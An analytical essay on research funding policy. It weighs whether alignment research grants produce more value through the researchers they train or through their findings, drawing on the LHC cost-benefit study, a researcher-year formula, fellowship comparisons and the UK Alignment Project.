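Martin and Tang concluded that nobody could rigorously compare the channels through which basic research produces benefits. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) cited that conclusion in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* but still attempted the comparison. They estimated the collider's costs from 1993 to 2025 at €13.5 billion, excluding the scientists' salaries, and its benefits at €16.4 billion.

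| Benefit | Value (€ billion) | Share of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Training of students and postdocs | 5.5 | 34% |
| Free software that others use | 3.3 | 20% |
| The public's pleasure in knowing of the discoveries | 3.2 | 20% |
| Visits, websites and news coverage | 2.1 | 13% |
| Extra profits for suppliers | 2.0 | 12% |
| Publications | 0.3 | 2% |

Training alone repaid 41 per cent of the cost, while publications repaid 2 per cent. On these figures, the training was worth about twenty times as much as the publications.

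Florio and colleagues estimated the value of the training by asking 384 current and former students and young researchers how much it would raise, or had raised, their salaries. Those who already had jobs put the gain at 9.3 per cent on average. The study added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees leave academia for better-paid work, and applied the total to a 40-year career. After discounting future earnings, the gain averages about €150,000 for each of roughly 36,800 trainees.

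The respondents had to guess what they would have earned without the collider, and there was no comparison group to check their guesses against. Current students expected about the same gain as former students reported, but both groups may have heard the same stories about the job market. If the true gain were half as large, the benefits would fall by €2.75 billion, and the collider's expected surplus of €2.9 billion would almost disappear.

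The figure for publications is low largely because of an accounting choice. Florio and colleagues assumed that the papers by the collider's own scientists were worth what they cost to write, which is mainly the scientists' salaries. They left out both the papers and the salaries because the two cancel. The remaining €277 million covers only other scientists' use of those papers. The omission doesn't change the surplus, but it lowers publications' share of the benefits. If the missing salaries came to €5 billion, the cost of 10,000 scientists at €50,000 a year for ten years (the pay and the period are invented), publications would be worth €5.3 billion, nearly as much as the training.

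The study also sets the value of all future applications of the discoveries to zero, since nobody can predict them. That is cautious when judging whether the collider was worth building, but when comparing the value of people with that of findings, it leaves out the main reason to expect the findings to be valuable. A cost-benefit model for a proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, also left out whatever its makers couldn't measure. According to *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024), its estimated benefits were still 35 per cent above costs.

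As with Martin and Tang's channels, the ranking depends on the definitions. Software is codified knowledge, like a paper, so we can count the free software with the publications. If we also add the public's interest in the discoveries, the findings and code are together worth €6.8 billion, more than the training.

### Why salaries mislead in alignment

When a physicist moves to an engineering firm and earns 12 per cent more, the extra pay is a reasonable guide to what the firm gains. An alignment researcher's salary is a much weaker guide to the value of their work. If a government evaluator finds a dangerous fault in a model, millions of people may be safer, but none of them pays the evaluator for it.

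The employers that pay most for the same skills are often companies that want more powerful models. Resolution pays well above the norms for nonprofits and universities but won't match the equity that frontier companies offer. Under the collider method, a grant would look more successful if its trainee left Resolution for a better-paid job on a capabilities team at one of those companies, and a grant that trained a badly paid auditor might seem to have achieved almost nothing.

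To value benefits that don't appear in anyone's salary, Florio and colleagues asked 1,027 university students in four countries how much they would pay each year for the collider's research, with €2 as the highest option. A funder could put a price on safer AI by asking the public a similar question, but would still need to know how much safety one more theorist adds. It is simpler to measure the benefit in years of alignment research and leave open what a year is worth.

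### Counting in researcher-years

The value of the people a grant trains is then:

value = N × r × c × g × y

N is the number of people trained, and r is retention. c is the chance that someone who stays in alignment would not have done so without the grant. g is how much more this person produces in a year than whoever would otherwise have filled the post, as a fraction of an ordinary researcher's output. y is the number of years the skills remain useful.

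The UK's Alignment Project gives a realistic grant size. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced a £27 million fund and the first 60 projects, or about £450,000 per project. Not all of these projects are theory, but the inputs below are for a hypothetical theory project of that size.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People trained (N) | 3 | Illustrative |
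| Retention (r) | 0.78 | Borrowed from MATS alumni, few of whom did theory |
| Would not otherwise have done the work (c) | 0.3 | Illustrative |
| Gain over a replacement (g) | 0.5 | Illustrative |
| Useful years (y) | 4 | Illustrative |

Multiplying these gives about 1.4 researcher-years, or 70 weeks at 50 working weeks a year. People are the main output of this grant only if its findings save other researchers less time than that. A paper that saved fourteen researchers five weeks each would be worth as much as the people.

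Most papers save other researchers little time and a few save them a lot, so it makes more sense to compare the value of the people trained with the value of the findings across the whole fund. The people trained on sixty such grants would contribute about 84 researcher-years. A single result that saved 85 researchers a year of work each would be worth more, even if the other 59 projects found nothing.

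The formula leaves out much of the benefit Pavitt had in mind, because it counts only people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. Research may also make those who would have entered the field anyway better at their jobs. If that 70 per cent become 10 per cent more productive, that adds nearly 0.7 researcher-years, for a total of about 2.1.

If AI systems take over the work early, the trainees may have only one useful year, which would reduce the original estimate of 1.4 researcher-years to 0.35. Other researchers would also have less time to use the findings, but they could start as soon as the paper appeared, while trainees would have to finish training first.

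A donor who cares about safety also has to subtract the harm from trainees who move into capabilities work. If 5 per cent do so, and c and g have the same values as before, the grant adds 0.09 years of capabilities work. If each of those years undoes one year of alignment research, the total hardly changes. If each undoes ten, only 0.5 researcher-years remain, and at about sixteen the grant does more harm than good through the people it trains. The true loss may be smaller, because a company with many good applicants for a capabilities post can easily replace any one of them.

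The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors compound. Missing replies to the MATS survey mean that retention could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.90. If c is between 0.1 and 0.5, g between 0.2 and 0.8, and the useful years between one and ten, the value of three trainees could be anything from 0.02 to 10.8 researcher-years, a 500-fold range. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether people are the main output of a particular grant. It is more useful for deciding what to measure, mainly c and g, which no alignment programme seems to have measured.

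### The same money spent on fellowships

At $1.33 to the pound, £450,000 is about $600,000, which would pay for 17 more MATS places at $35,000 each. Assuming the same retention, counterfactual, gain and useful years, those places would produce about 8 researcher-years, compared with 1.4 from the research grant.

This probably overstates the value of the fellowships. A few months of training should add less skill than a few years, and a very selective programme takes many people who would have succeeded anyway. Lowering c to 0.15 and g to 0.3 for the fellows only gives 2.4 researcher-years, which is still more than the research grant yields through people. However, the fellowships also rely on mentors whose salaries someone else pays.

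With these inputs, training alone does not justify the research grant. The grant's findings would have to be worth at least one researcher-year to match the less successful fellowships, and between six and seven to match the more successful ones. Training alone would be enough only if each of the grant's three trainees were worth at least 5.7 fellows, because the same money pays for 17 fellows. With the lower inputs for fellows, a trainee is worth about 3.3 of them. A doctoral student with three years of close supervision might be worth more than that, but 5.7 is hard to believe without evidence.

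### What a funder who believed the claim would do

A funder who thought people were the main output would want a beginner on every project and enough of an experienced researcher's time to teach them. Suppose a senior theorist costs £150,000 a year and a doctoral student £37,500. A grant of £450,000 could pay for the theorist full time for three years, or for the theorist half time and two students over the same period.

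The second option gives up a year and a half of senior research in return for six years of student work. If a student's year is worth a quarter of the theorist's, the two options produce the same amount of research, and the training adds about 0.9 researcher-years with the earlier inputs. But students in a mathematical field may need two years before they contribute anything. In that case the second option has a net loss of one year of senior research and the same 0.9 gain from training, so the two options are about equal.

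Some funders pay for people through a separate programme. The US Department of Energy plans a fellowship for 100 doctoral candidates from 2027, with $20 million to launch it, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*. The students will combine their own science with training in AI, and spend summers at a national laboratory and a private company. The fellowship will run alongside 297 research grants that apply AI to science. Separate budgets make it easier to judge the fellowships by their students and the grants by their findings, but there may then be even less reason to include beginners in the research grants.

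Alignment theory may soon need something similar, since Resolution doesn't plan to train beginners. Resolution argues that healthy fields depend on contact between generations, and has asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. A funder could pay for such posts at universities or smaller institutes, and ask Resolution's theorists to spend some time mentoring.

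Our imaginary funder would also have to accept that some projects will fail. A student who spends a year on a conjecture that turns out to be false may learn a lot about which problems are worth attempting. The funder could consider that year well spent if the student can explain what went wrong and then chooses a better problem. It should also ask for a written account of the failure, so that others can learn from it without hiring the student.

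Finally, the funder would record everyone who worked on a project, including those who left early, and find out what they were doing after one, three and five years. It would also ask each person at the start what they would do without the post. The answers would be guesses, but more reliable than guesses made five years later.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's Alignment Project mostly follows the opposite model, in which funders pay for research and treat training as incidental. UK AISI describes its purpose as building tools and techniques that make future AI systems beneficial and reliable, although it also calls expanding the field an international priority. Companies supply part of the money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues chiefly for new ideas, on the grounds that current methods may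 fail to scale and the field would then need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outsiders.

The project does welcome newcomers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invites people who are only starting to explore the field, and AISI sorts its research questions by discipline so that economists, for example, can find the relevant ones quickly. One grant went to a team that includes the established economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

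But the project is much more open to people who are new to alignment than to people who are new to research. Applicants had to list their team's five most relevant earlier outputs, and assessors looked for expertise, experience and a track record. Like PIBBSS, the project mainly brings trained researchers into the field. Grants can pay salaries, but a beginner could take part only if an established team chose to hire one.

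They had little incentive, however. The guidance sets out five criteria for the first stage: whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of them concerns how many people the project will train or what they will learn. To show that a proposal was actionable, applicants had to promise tangible outputs and explain how they would spread their findings. The final report covers findings, deliverables and outcomes. A team could propose training as one of its outcomes, but the guidance doesn't require it.

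AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This is a sensible way to buy research, but it is awkward for projects that fail while training people well. If the milestone is to prove a theorem, a team that discovers the theorem is false may have trouble showing that it delivered. AISI could avoid this by agreeing to a milestone such as finding out whether the theorem is true.

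The project does more to pass on tacit knowledge through its staff. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised grantees continuing mentorship from AISI's scientists. That help depends on who works there. The alignment team ran the project, and several of its members, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have since left to start Resolution. AISI still has the research agenda and the application forms, but the people who left presumably took much of what they had learned from judging so many proposals.

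The programme's future is also uncertain. When the government announced the grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes. Gaps like this probably harm training more than findings, because a graduate who needs a post this autumn will take one in another field, while a published proof will still be available in two years.

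AISI could still use the first round to measure the missing inputs. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving 41 shortlisted teams unfunded. If each shortlisted team had named three junior researchers, AISI could compare the later careers of 180 people on funded projects with those of 123 on unfunded ones. That is roughly enough people to detect a difference between 80 and 65 per cent in the share who work on alignment. Members of the same team tend to follow similar paths, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than if it came from 303 unrelated people. Any difference might also arise because the funded teams were better to begin with.

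Another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, awards up to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* says that proposals to the fund should offer research that would not otherwise happen. AISI could ask the same counterfactual question about people. A team might explain, for example, that its proposed student has an offer to do a doctorate in pure mathematics and no other way into alignment.

### When teams work to the measure

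If funders reward teams for the number of people they train, teams will report larger numbers, which is another case of Goodhart's law. In the example above, a team could take on six students instead of three without adding supervision. If the gain over a replacement then drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the number in the annual report doubles while the value of the people falls from 1.4 to 1.1 researcher-years.

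Rewarding retention has a similar problem, because the easiest way to raise it is to pick people who are already committed to alignment. Suppose retention rises from 78 to 95 per cent, but the chance that a trainee would not otherwise have done the work falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The programme looks better, but its value drops from 1.4 to 0.6.

Deadlines can distort training too. The Department of Energy wants its fellows to finish their doctorates in four years instead of six or seven. It will hold universities responsible if fellows take longer, but the students won't lose support. This gives supervisors a good reason to suggest safe topics. A student given a safe topic will probably finish on time but get less practice in choosing problems, the part of research training that Pavitt's argument most depends on.

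A funder can reduce these temptations by keeping career data out of decisions about individual teams and using it only to compare types of grant several years later. It could also test a random sample of former trainees on an unfamiliar task, such as finding planted errors in a safety argument, with examiners who don't know which programme each trainee attended. Teams might coach their students for the test, but that would do less damage than chasing headcount, because a student who learns to find errors in unfamiliar safety arguments has gained a skill that auditors and funders need.
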